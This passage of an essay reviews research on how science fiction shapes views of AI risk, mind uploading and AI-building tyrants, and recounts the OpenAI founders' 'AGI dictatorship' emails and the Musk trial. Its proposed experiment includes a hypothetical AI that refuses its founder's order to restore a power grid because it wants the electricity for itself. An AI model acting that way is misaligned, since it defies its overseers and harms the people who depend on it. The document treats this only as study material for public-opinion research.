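The two groups differ by only five points on takeover. Nader and colleagues report this as statistically significant, but with 175 people in the smaller group, a gap that small could easily be chance. The other differences are larger. People who believed the films felt more hopeful about AI and were less likely to mention jobs and surveillance, dangers that the news covers more than Hollywood does.

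That result would be surprising if films mainly frightened the people who believed them. But the question was about entertainment in general, and nobody knows which films each person had in mind. When Nader and colleagues asked what images AI brings to mind, more respondents chose helpful robots (647) than killer robots (527). People's expectations could also affect which films they believe, since someone who already expects AI to do wonderful things will find a film about such an AI believable.

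### Frightening stories and support for uploading

Fiction might have more influence on opinions about mind uploading, because nobody has experienced it first-hand. In February 2024 the survey firm Qualtrics asked 1,015 American adults how much they supported or opposed developing the technology, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average answer was 1.72, slightly closer to opposition than to support.

Each step up in science fiction viewing, again measured at four levels, predicted 0.27 points more support for uploading. This coefficient is almost certainly unstandardised, meaning it is in points on the answer scale, because the analysis software reports unstandardised coefficients by default. The highest level of viewing is three steps above the lowest, so the predicted difference between them is 3 × 0.27, or about 0.8 points. For an otherwise average person, predicted support is about 1.4 at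 the lowest level, which leans against uploading, and about 2.2 at the highest, which is just in favour. If the coefficient were standardised, the difference would be about 1.1 points.

The survey also measured absorption by asking regular viewers how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt in science fiction. Each step up in absorption predicted 0.09 points more belief that people will develop uploading, on a scale from 0 to 3, or about a quarter of a point across the whole range of absorption. But more absorbed viewers did not support uploading any more than others. Support was related to how much science fiction people watched, though those who watched more were not significantly more likely to think that uploading would come.

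This fits transportation theory only partly. The absorption score is also flawed, since people who rarely watched science fiction automatically scored zero, which means it partly measures how much people watch. It is also easier to get absorbed in a story about uploading if you already think uploading could happen.

Overall film and television viewing was not linked to any of these opinions, so the link with science fiction reflects either the genre itself or the kind of person who chooses it. Following science news predicted support for uploading more strongly than science fiction did, at 0.42 points a step compared with 0.27. The analysis adjusted for age, gender, politics, religion, education and income, but not for trust in science, which Brewer and colleagues had included in their survey of attitudes to AI. Part of the link between science fiction and support for uploading may therefore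 come from people who like both science and science fiction.

The link with support is still surprising, because uploading so often goes badly on screen. In "White Christmas", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, a man keeps uploaded minds as servants. In another episode, "Black Museum", an uploaded man is electrocuted again and again. The exception is "San Junipero", in which two dead lovers happily reunite in a simulated town.

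A frightening story can be associated with more support for a technology because it still shows the technology working. Someone horrified by "Black Museum" may blame the person running the machine and still want the afterlife in "San Junipero". The science communication scholar David Kirby cites *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) as a precedent, a horror film about virtual reality that made people enthusiastic about developing it. A film about a tyrant who uploads himself could likewise make some viewers want to be uploaded too. But the survey had no question about which titles people had seen, so it can't show that the grim ones increased support.

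### Living forever and military power

The British survey by Cave and colleagues asked about immortality and dominance, two of the things a tyrant wants. It presented eight statements about AI, four hopes and four fears, to an online panel of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the country. Those who had heard of AI rated each statement from 1 to 10, first for how concerned or excited it made them and then for how likely it was to come true. The percentages below group scores of 1 to 3 and scores of 8 to 10. The two fears included are those that Cave and Dihal had paired with immortality and dominance.

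| Statement | Had heard of the idea | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Dominance | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

Only two statements, one about immortality and one about AI making daily life easier, excited more people than they worried. But the immortality statement mentioned AI revolutionising "medicine, treatment and drugs" before it mentioned living forever, so some respondents may have been excited about better medicine rather than immortality. It also said that "we" could live forever. A respondent who liked that idea might have felt differently about a billionaire living forever while everyone else died.

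Far more people expected dominance than immortality. But the dominance statement was about smarter weapons for the country's armed forces, so the answers don't show what people would think of one man controlling those weapons.

The survey had no question about what people watched, so it can't link any of these opinions to films. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots but only 14 mentioned fiction. More men than women had heard of immortality through AI (22 percent against 15), and also of dominance and uprising. Cave and colleagues suggest this could be because science fiction was aimed at adolescent boys for most of its history. That explanation is reasonable but untested.

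### What sixty students could imagine

Surveys mostly ask people to choose from prewritten answers. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) instead interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, who could answer in their own words. They interviewed 30 students between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and another 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. None were studying science or engineering, and only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

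The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely. They asked separately what the student expected to happen. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it.

Mentioning a film is weak evidence that it influenced the speaker. About a third of the students used titles as shorthand, and one answered the question about a bad future with "Like the Matrix!" because the interviewer would know what that meant. Pintér's review describes a similar habit in 20 British focus groups that Emmy Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger ran on genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. Participants often brought up science fiction as a joke or a metaphor, but seldom as a source of facts.

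Some of the Budapest students had picked up the plots second-hand. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." The surveys would count him as unexposed to the film. If people who never watch a film learn its plot from jokes and conversations, comparing them with viewers will underestimate the film's influence.

More than half of the students found the bad future easier to describe. They talked about uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. Their descriptions of good futures were shorter and closer to the present, with better healthcare, voice-controlled houses and robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and attribute it to the lack of hopeful stories. They may be right, but disasters could be easier to describe regardless of what people watch, just as most people would find more to say about a terrible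 holiday than a pleasant one.

Only two of the students considered science fiction highly realistic and only six thought it entirely unrealistic, while most of the others thought it exaggerated something real. The students typically placed the extreme plots 100 to 200 years away, which gives people little reason to act now. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. A few students found the films so relentlessly negative that they came to think better of AI.

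The second group relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by computers. Students in the first group had often assumed that AI would not produce real art for a very long time, if ever, but hardly anyone in the second group thought so. Using these tools seems to have weakened the films' influence, although some students thought that a machine that already talks so fluently made the films more believable. The news had also changed between the two sets of interviews, so using a chatbot may not be the whole explanation. AI has improved a great deal since February 2025, and students asked today might think the extreme plots are less far off.

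### Who rules in these answers

In the bad futures that Vicsek and Pinter quote from students, the ruler is always a machine, and none of the quoted students describes a person who uses AI to rule. One student imagined robots operating at "a kind of dictatorship level" and oppressing humans, who would then live in smaller civilisations. Another estimated that four out of five robot films are about robots taking control. A poll of 1,008 Poles in May 2023, part of a SWPS University report on AI in popular culture, found a similar focus on the machine. The main worries were that AI could take a human form (48 percent), become independent of people (47 percent) or form close relationships with them (45 percent).

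Survey respondents occasionally mention dangerous people. When Brewer and colleagues asked what came to mind about AI, 39 of the 1,936 respondents gave answers that the researchers classed as "Big Brother/surveillance". Big Brother is the dictator in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, so some of those people may have been thinking of a human ruler, but others may have meant only surveillance, such as phones listening to them. In the British survey, one person complained that governments were too weak to control "the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence".

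The clearest example comes from focus groups that Nader and colleagues held at the University of Texas, where students and staff watched clips from *Terminator 2* and other films. One participant said that AI would not cause a doomsday, but "someone would cause a doomsday scenario with AI". This participant feared a person with a powerful tool, as in stories about human takeover, but was talking about destruction rather than rule.

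When a question mentions the people who control AI, respondents seem more willing to express distrust of them. Nader and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which most respondents thought AI would benefit the wealthy and harm the poor. The 2023 YouGov poll about tech executives is consistent with this.

The surveys of viewers hardly ever mention tyrants who build AI. Vicsek and Pinter's interviewers asked about a bad future to which robots and AI contribute, which encourages answers about robots. The list of statements in the British survey included computers becoming "more powerful than us", but not a person becoming so. Someone who feared a president with an army of obedient machines could have chosen only the statement about smarter weapons.

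## What experiments show about stories changing minds

When researchers choose at random who watches a film, any later difference between the groups is due to either the film or chance, and a large enough sample makes chance an unlikely explanation. Some experiments on fiction and AI have samples too small for that, and some test something much weaker than a story, such as a picture of the Terminator.

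The results come in different units, but most can be converted into standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. Typically, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose a film made people more worried about AI by 0.15 standard deviations. If you picked one viewer and one non-viewer at random, the viewer would be the more worried of the two about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the film had no effect. You wouldn't notice that difference among your friends, but it could matter in a national vote.

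### A kindly robot

For *Meaning Through Fiction* (2016), Appel, Krause and colleagues showed full-length films to 56 students, most of them women. Twenty-nine saw *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends his service robot. The other 27 saw *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. The students answered questions after the film and again two weeks later.

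Students who had seen the robot film had a clearer idea of what a humanlike robot is. Those with a clearer idea felt more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected were more willing to buy or use one. The same pattern appeared two weeks later, so it was not just an effect of the students' mood that evening.

Only the first step in that chain rests on random assignment. The researchers decided who saw which film, but not who felt close to robots, and a student who already liked gadgets might have felt close to robots and wanted to buy one. With fewer than 30 people in each group, a direct comparison would reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.75 standard deviations. Appel and colleagues reply that a test of an indirect chain needs fewer people. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the film caused the later steps.

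The robot in the film is also a helpful companion. The experiment suggests that a film can make an unfamiliar machine easier to imagine, but it can't show whether viewers would want a machine they first encountered through a story about Peter Weyland.

### Killer robots in words and pictures

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to scare people. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans in a 2018 paper, which they summarised for the political science site Good Authority. They varied whether the survey called the weapons "killer robots". They also asked half the sample which science fiction films they had seen, to bring the films to mind, and then asked about the weapons. The other half got these questions in the reverse order.

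Neither change affected opinion in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and being reminded of the films strengthened the opposition of the keenest fans. The link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation. The reminder was assigned at random, but an effect found only in a small subgroup is more likely to be a fluke than one found across the whole sample.

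The experiment is better evidence about the campaigners' slogan than about films, since answering a question about *The Terminator* is very different from watching it. The slogan apparently isn't why so many Americans oppose these weapons. When respondents gave their reasons in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most raised moral or tactical objections.

Pictures from films did little better. Brewer and colleagues' March 2020 survey, which found almost no link between science fiction viewing and support for AI, also included an experiment, described in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021). The researchers gave all 1,936 respondents a definition of AI, and most also got a sentence or a picture. One sentence said that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another said that it "could spell the end of humanity". Some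 people read both sentences and some neither. The pictures showed Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, two friendly-looking robots, or the villains of the *Terminator* films and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*.

On the scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one. Bingaman and colleagues report this gap as 0.17 standard deviations. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no sentence, whose average was 2.50. The pictures made no significant difference by themselves.

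Sentences and pictures did have some effect in combination. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful sentence came with the voice assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, when the frightening sentence came with the film villains. This gap overstates the effect because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups. With about 120 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.3 points. Still, the words and pictures matched best in those two groups, and chance would not often produce that pattern. Film villains may frighten people about real AI mainly when someone tells them that the resemblance is serious.

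All of these answers came straight after the sentences and pictures, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day.

### Stories about bad rulers

The closest evidence on tyrants comes from fiction without AI. In *The Hunger Games*, a cruel government forces children to fight to the death on television, and a girl named Katniss inspires a rebellion. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments with 272 adults and about 700 students. In each experiment, one group read about 1,700 words from the start of the novel and watched 18 minutes of scenes from the films. A control group read and watched nothing before answering the questions.

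Jones and Paris asked how justified various actions are against a government that people see as unjust, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). These are the averages for the 550 people in the *Hunger Games* and control groups of all three experiments.

| Action | No story | *The Hunger Games* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 | −1 |
| Damaging property | 28 | 34 | +6 |
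| Cyber-attacks | 30 | 34 | +5 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 | +6 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 | +7 |

(The difference for cyber-attacks is 5 because of rounding.) Judging from the margins of error, 7 points is about 0.3 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for about half an hour of reading and watching. Jones and Paris found similar effects with a second story, *Divergent*, in the first experiment. Most people in every group still thought that armed rebellion was rarely justified.

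In their summary for Good Authority, Jones and Paris conclude that the story itself matters, beyond the violence and protest in it. In their second experiment, they showed some students clips from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have plenty of violence but no tyrant. In the third, other students read and watched real news about the Thai protests of 2013 and 2014, in which the police used tear gas and water cannon. Neither the clips nor the news had much effect.

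Jones and Paris's data fit a simpler explanation, that any gripping film might leave people readier for drastic action. Students who watched *The Hunger Games* felt far more inspired, interested and upset than those who watched car chases, and more so than those who watched the news from Thailand. The third experiment is also weaker evidence than it seems. Students who had seen *The Hunger Games* scored 5 points higher than the control group on both violent protest and armed rebellion, but with fewer than 100 people in each group, gaps that size could easily be due to chance. The difference from the students who saw the news was clearer, but Jones and Paris tested only for increases, which makes an increase easier to find.

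They also asked whether people trusted politicians, and the story did not reduce trust at all. *The Hunger Games* made people somewhat more willing to fight an unjust ruler, but apparently no more likely to think their own rulers were dishonest. This bears on whether films about AI-building tyrants would make the public suspicious of real founders.

A story about an AI-building tyrant might not even have the first of these effects. Katniss shows ordinary people how to resist, and viewers want her to win. In most of the AI stories, a scientist, another rich man or the machine itself brings the tyrant down, rather than ordinary people. Viewers may learn that such a man is dangerous, but not what they could do about him.

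Jones and Paris asked their questions in the same session as the clips, whereas many fans spend years with a series. PsyPost's *Reading The Hunger Games can reduce prejudice and promote collective action* describes a longer trial, in which researchers randomly divided 89 Italian high school pupils into two groups. One group read the books over the school year and met to discuss important passages, and the other did neither. This is much closer to how a book might influence somebody in real life, but any difference between the groups could have come from the discussions rather than the books.

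### Warnings without a plot

Researchers have tested articles about the risks of AI more directly. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 people in the United States between January and May 2026, before and after they read several articles about AI. Of these, 97 read warnings of disaster, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. The other 718 read neutral articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Half of these articles used human-like wording, for example that nobody fully understands how the models "think", and the other half made the same points in more mechanical language.

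People who read the warnings came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith that testing could make AI safe, while the human-like wording made no clear difference. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence for these changes with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change and no change. The data fit a change about 147,000 times better than no change for opinions of AI's effect on society, and about 37 times better for faith in safety testing. The result was inconclusive for opinions on whether humans might lose control of AI.

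The finding about society is more trustworthy than the one about safety testing, because participants answered the same question before and after reading. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing the second time, always in the same order, so the questions may explain part of the change. The only comparison for participants who read warnings was with their own earlier answers, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected after reading three alarming articles in a row.

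The warnings did not change whom people blamed. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI itself by responsibility for some harm, such as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours for a restaurant. The data fitted no change in the rankings of users and developers three to five times better than they fitted a change. So a text can make people think worse of AI without making them blame its developers more.

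A short text can also change how people understand AI, or what they want governments to do. The FrameWorks Institute, an American group that studies how to explain social issues, tested several definitions of AI, and 21 percent of participants said their understanding had changed. Its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that the two best definitions made people less likely to focus on AI as something conscious. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment, and the good news reduced support for regulation.

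Experts may be harder to persuade, though the evidence is thin. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 researchers and engineers, 87 of whom got past the reading task. Each received one of four texts: a passage by Stuart Russell on why a machine might not do what people want, an older warning by Bill Joy about several technologies, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophe. Before and after reading, they rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

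Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Field suggests that experts have settled worldviews and may defend them. But with about 22 people for each text, he could have reliably detected only a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. The experts may have been stubborn, or the texts may have had an ordinary effect that was too small for this survey to detect. He didn't survey them again later.

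### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Some critics of the AI industry say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm that AI does now, such as biased decisions about loans. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one version of this argument, in which talk of extinction makes AI sound impressive, which brings in hype and investment, and this distracts from present harms.

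Both premises are open to doubt. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the hype and investment, and it could also have prompted the talk of extinction. More investment need not reduce attention to bias, since a company with more customers has more reason to worry about embarrassing them.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits, and then asked what worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms, which already worried them more than catastrophe did.

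This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction pushes out fear of losing a job. It doesn't show what happens in a parliament, where time is limited. A committee whose members all care about both extinction and biased lending might still have only one afternoon for AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also treats the experiment as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise or the attention of regulators.

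### Why an article is a poor substitute for a story

A story about AI risk shows events happening instead of making a claim that a sceptical reader can check for flaws. If the theory of narrative transportation is right, such a story could persuade someone who would have dismissed the same idea in a newspaper article.

In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), Martina Mara and Markus Appel compared the effects of a short story and a leaflet. Before meeting Telenoid, a humanlike robot, some of the 75 participants read the story, some read a leaflet about the robot and some read nothing. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie than either of the other groups did. Researchers therefore can't assume that an article about AI risk would have the same effect as a film.

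But people can also discount a story because it is obviously made up. Appel and colleagues describe an experiment by David Rapp and others in which people read fiction and then answered questions about the real world. Readers relied on information from fantastic stories, but less than they did on information from stories set in ordinary surroundings. So *Mountainhead*, which is about men with phones in a house in Utah, might change more minds than *Prometheus*, which is set on a distant moon.

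The effect of being absorbed in a story is hard to test because researchers cannot assign people to be absorbed. Bisk (2025) summarises an experiment by Jessica Black and Jennifer Barnes, who had 221 people watch either science fiction or realistic television. The two groups did not differ overall in creativity or moral imagination afterwards. Among those who watched science fiction, the more engaged viewers scored higher, but this may be because imaginative people find science fiction more engaging.

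Stories are also more ambiguous than articles. An article that predicts extinction pushes every reader in the same direction, while viewers of *Transcendence* may form opposite opinions of uploading, which would cancel out in an average.

Stories may also become more persuasive over time. An earlier paper by Appel and Tobias Richter is titled "Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase over Time", and one possible reason for such an increase is that people remember an idea after forgetting that it came from a story. An experimenter who questions viewers only on the day they see a film could therefore underestimate its effect.

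### One story with two villains

None of these experiments compared different kinds of villain. Bingaman and colleagues used pictures of evil machines, and Jones and Paris used an evil government with no AI. Their results can't show whether a story about a power-hungry founder affects people differently from a story about a machine that escapes. The difference matters to some experts. One respondent to Field's survey wrote that the pressing risk was not an evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

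A suitable, fairly simple experiment would give readers one of two versions of a short story in which a founder called Marsh builds an AI that runs a country's electricity grid. In both versions, the capital loses power one winter evening and eleven hospital patients die. In the founder version, Marsh has ordered the blackout and will end it when the government resigns. In the escape version, he is trying to restore the power, but the AI refuses because it wants the electricity for its own computers. Everything else, including the length, would stay the same.

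The founder version has both a worse man and a more obedient machine. A third version, in which Marsh orders the blackout and the AI then refuses to end it, would help separate the effects of these differences, and would be closest to the usual plot about a tyrant. Another group should read an unrelated story, perhaps about a shipwreck, to show whether any version changes opinion.

The questions should be about the real world, because readers of the founder version will obviously blame Marsh for what Marsh did.

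- **Blame:** Readers would hear about a new case, in which a delivery company's AI shuts down a competitor's warehouse. They would rank the company's boss, the AI's developers and the AI itself by responsibility, much as Hou and colleagues asked people to do.
- **Likelihood:** They would estimate the chance that a person or small group will use AI to seize a country within 20 years, and separately the chance that an AI will escape its makers' control.
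- **Policy:** They would divide a fixed budget between inspectors who check who commands the most powerful AI systems and engineers who work on keeping those systems under control. If researchers asked about each separately, most people would probably support both.

Readers would answer straight after the story and again a month later. If the founder version raised only the estimate for human takeover, and the escape version only the estimate for loss of control, the choice of villain would affect which risk readers expect. If both versions raised both estimates equally, readers would be getting little more than a general feeling that AI is dangerous.

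The two versions share most of their plot, so the difference between them is likely to be small. An effect of 0.15 standard deviations is a sensible target, since Bingaman and colleagues found 0.17 between two flatly opposed sentences. The number of readers needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.15² = 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 697

or about 700. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real, which researchers call 80 percent power. The 2 is there because luck affects the averages of both groups.

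Several things could raise the number of readers needed above 700 per group. If the true effect were half as large, each group would need four times as many, or about 2,800. Testing three outcomes makes a chance finding more likely, and using a stricter standard to allow for that would raise the number from 700 to about 930. If a fifth of readers failed to come back after a month, the researchers would have to start with about 870 in each group to finish with 700.

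One pair of stories would not settle the matter, because Marsh might be an unusually convincing villain. Jones and Paris tried two different series for a similar reason. Dividing the same readers among several pairs of stories by different writers would give a more reliable answer.

The result would be useful to people who advise on how to discuss AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from narratives centred on corporate interests and inevitable harm, and a typical story about an AI-building tyrant has both. That may be good advice, but a story about a founder could also make readers more supportive of inspecting companies. At the $16.50 that Hou and colleagues paid each participant, 1,400 readers would cost about $23,000, plus the cost of bringing them back a month later.

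## Founders and officials as an audience for these stories

Surveys and experiments estimate a story's effect on the average viewer, but a handful of founders and officials make many of the decisions about AI. A film that left the public unmoved could still matter if it changed the mind of one person who runs a laboratory. Nobody can run an experiment on these few people, so the evidence consists of emails, testimony and anecdotes, which vary a lot in strength. Influence is documented if someone in a position to know says that a story affected a decision. It is plausible if a person knew the story and acted as it might suggest, but had other reasons too. A mere resemblance between a real event and a story is not evidence of influence.

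### The "AGI dictatorship" emails

OpenAI began with an argument much like Daniel Cliff's. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a LessWrong collection of emails from Musk's later lawsuit. Google owned DeepMind, the London laboratory run by Demis Hassabis. In February 2016 Musk told his colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he wrote that they had created OpenAI to keep any single company or person from controlling the technology.

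By 2017 OpenAI, then a non-profit, needed billions of dollars for computers. Its founders agreed to set up a company that could take investors' money, but then fell out over who would control it. OpenAI (2024) says in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive. Musk's own email of 13 September is milder. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence.

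That growth would have depended on Musk. His proposal let him appoint four directors and gave the other founders three seats, and adding a director required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors. Any two of his appointees could therefore have blocked new directors and preserved his majority.

On 20 September, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of the other founders, told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want this, but they thought the negotiation had shown otherwise. They wrote that OpenAI existed "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so they considered it "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator". Musk had pointed out that they could always leave. They replied that the company would matter much more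 than any individual in it once it was close to AGI.

They had doubts about Altman too. In the same email, they asked him why he cared so much about the title of chief executive and how AGI fitted in with his political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough. He left the board in 2018, started a rival company, xAI, in 2023, and sued in 2024.

### What the trial added

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and each side portrayed the other as unfit to control AI. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of manipulating him into giving $38 million to a charity that they then used to enrich themselves. He testified that he had supported a for-profit arm but objected to their "stealing the charity" (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer implied that Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in charge (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy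 in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026).

Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) recounts Altman's testimony that the other founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI when he died, and that Musk had said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman also said Musk promised to keep control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract to that effect. Altman was recalling a conversation from nearly nine years earlier with someone who was now suing him. If his account is accurate, Musk was thinking of passing control down through his family, as mortal rulers usually do.

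Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty in return. Former directors testified that they had dismissed him in 2023 because he was not candid and resisted oversight. *Artificial* dramatises that episode.

The documents and testimony also showed how much Hassabis had preoccupied Musk. AIChief's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head* reports that Brockman said the first thing he remembered Musk asking at an early dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes a 2018 message in which Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, urged Musk to find a way to "slow Demis down". Musk doubted that he could.

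The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that on 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, so the trial did not settle who was right. Musk said he would appeal. Earlier, the judge had told the lawyers that she suspected many people "do not want to put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands", according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026).

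### Where the fear of a dictator came from

Sutskever and Brockman's email about an AGI dictatorship doesn't mention a novel or a film. They argued from the proposed structure and from Musk's behavior during the negotiations, and anyone who had watched a founder refuse to share power could have reached the same conclusion. A film could still have influenced them, since people seldom list their influences in business emails, but the email shows only that their fear resembled the stories.

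Musk's fear of AI has a better-documented origin in a conversation with Hassabis. According to an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography in Time, Musk told Hassabis in a factory canteen that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on it. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, told a livelier version in which Hassabis says that his AI could build its own rocket and follow Musk to Mars. Musk later tried to buy DeepMind and lost it to Google, so some of his alarm about Hassabis may have been resentment.

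Fiction gave Musk some of his vocabulary. A LessWrong review of Mallaby's book says that Musk called Hassabis an evil genius and cited as evidence *Evil Genius*, a computer game Hassabis had worked on. "One mind to rule the world" sounds like the inscription on the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. In court Musk gave *The Terminator* as the bad outcome of AI and *Star Trek* as the good one, according to Fortune (2026). The students in Budapest used film titles in the same way, to make a point quickly. None of this suggests that Musk got the idea from the films.

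The case that a novel influenced Hassabis is stronger. According to the same review, he identifies powerfully with Ender Wiggin, the hero of Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* (1985), a gifted boy whom the military trains on a space station for a war against aliens. Hassabis used to imagine gathering elite scientists at a secluded centre to build a safe superintelligence. Mallaby describes the idea as a mixture of Ender's station and the Manhattan Project. This hope for one careful project with no competitors is presumably what Musk took for a plan to rule the world.

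The novel may plausibly have influenced that hope, but the Manhattan Project alone could have suggested the same plan. AI founders seem to like comparisons to the Manhattan Project at least as much as any from fiction. Mallaby told his audience that Altman mentions that he shares a birthday with Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the bomb laboratory. Hassabis was delighted that another physicist had thought of the nuclear chain reaction at a pedestrian crossing outside what later became DeepMind's first office.

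### The Culture on the founders' bookshelves

Iain M. Banks, a Scottish socialist who died in 2013, may be the most popular author among the founders. His Culture novels describe a civilisation in which people can have almost anything they want without working, and artificial intelligences called Minds run nearly everything. Hassabis has recommended the series in interviews as a hopeful picture of life after AGI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic ends his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) with *The Player of Games*, in which a visitor from the Culture defeats the ruler of a cruel empire at the game that decides who governs it.

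Musk has painted the names of Banks's spaceships, such as *Just Read the Instructions*, on the floating platforms where SpaceX lands its rockets, as Vice's *Why Are Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg Reading Utopian Sci-Fi* points out. This documents Banks's influence only on the platforms' names. In 2024 Musk told a conference that AI would probably bring about Banks's "space socialism", according to Language Log's *The future of AI*.

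Critics say Elon Musk has misunderstood Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Walter (2026), in *Why Elon Musk can never understand Iain M. Banks*, agrees that the Culture is the automated luxury Musk claims to be building, but thinks his class prevents him from seeing what else it is. Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* calls his fondness for the novels paradoxical and notes that in 2018 he described himself as a socialist, though not the kind who takes resources from the most productive people.

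Banks said that he "pretty much" despised American libertarianism. The free-market Adam Smith Institute quotes this remark in *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here*, but sides with Musk and Jeff Bezos against their critics. The Culture can do without money because its machines produce more than anyone needs. One possible defence of the two men is that a businessman may sincerely believe that companies like his are the way to reach that abundance.

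That defence leaves out who owns the machines in the meantime. In Banks's novels nobody owns the Minds, which are citizens like everyone else, so a founder who took the novels as a plan would eventually have to give up control of what he had built. If Altman's testimony is right, Musk wouldn't promise in writing in 2017 to give up even part of his control. The novels don't encourage tyranny, and a reader who wants to rule has to ignore much of what is in them. Reading Banks is therefore no reason to suspect a founder of wanting to be a tyrant.

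### Do billionaires treat fiction as a programme?

The British science fiction writer Charles Stross makes a broader accusation in an essay for Scientific American: today's billionaires absorbed a dangerous political outlook from the classic American science fiction of their youth and are now trying to make that fiction real. He thinks they have mistaken cautionary novels for instruction manuals.

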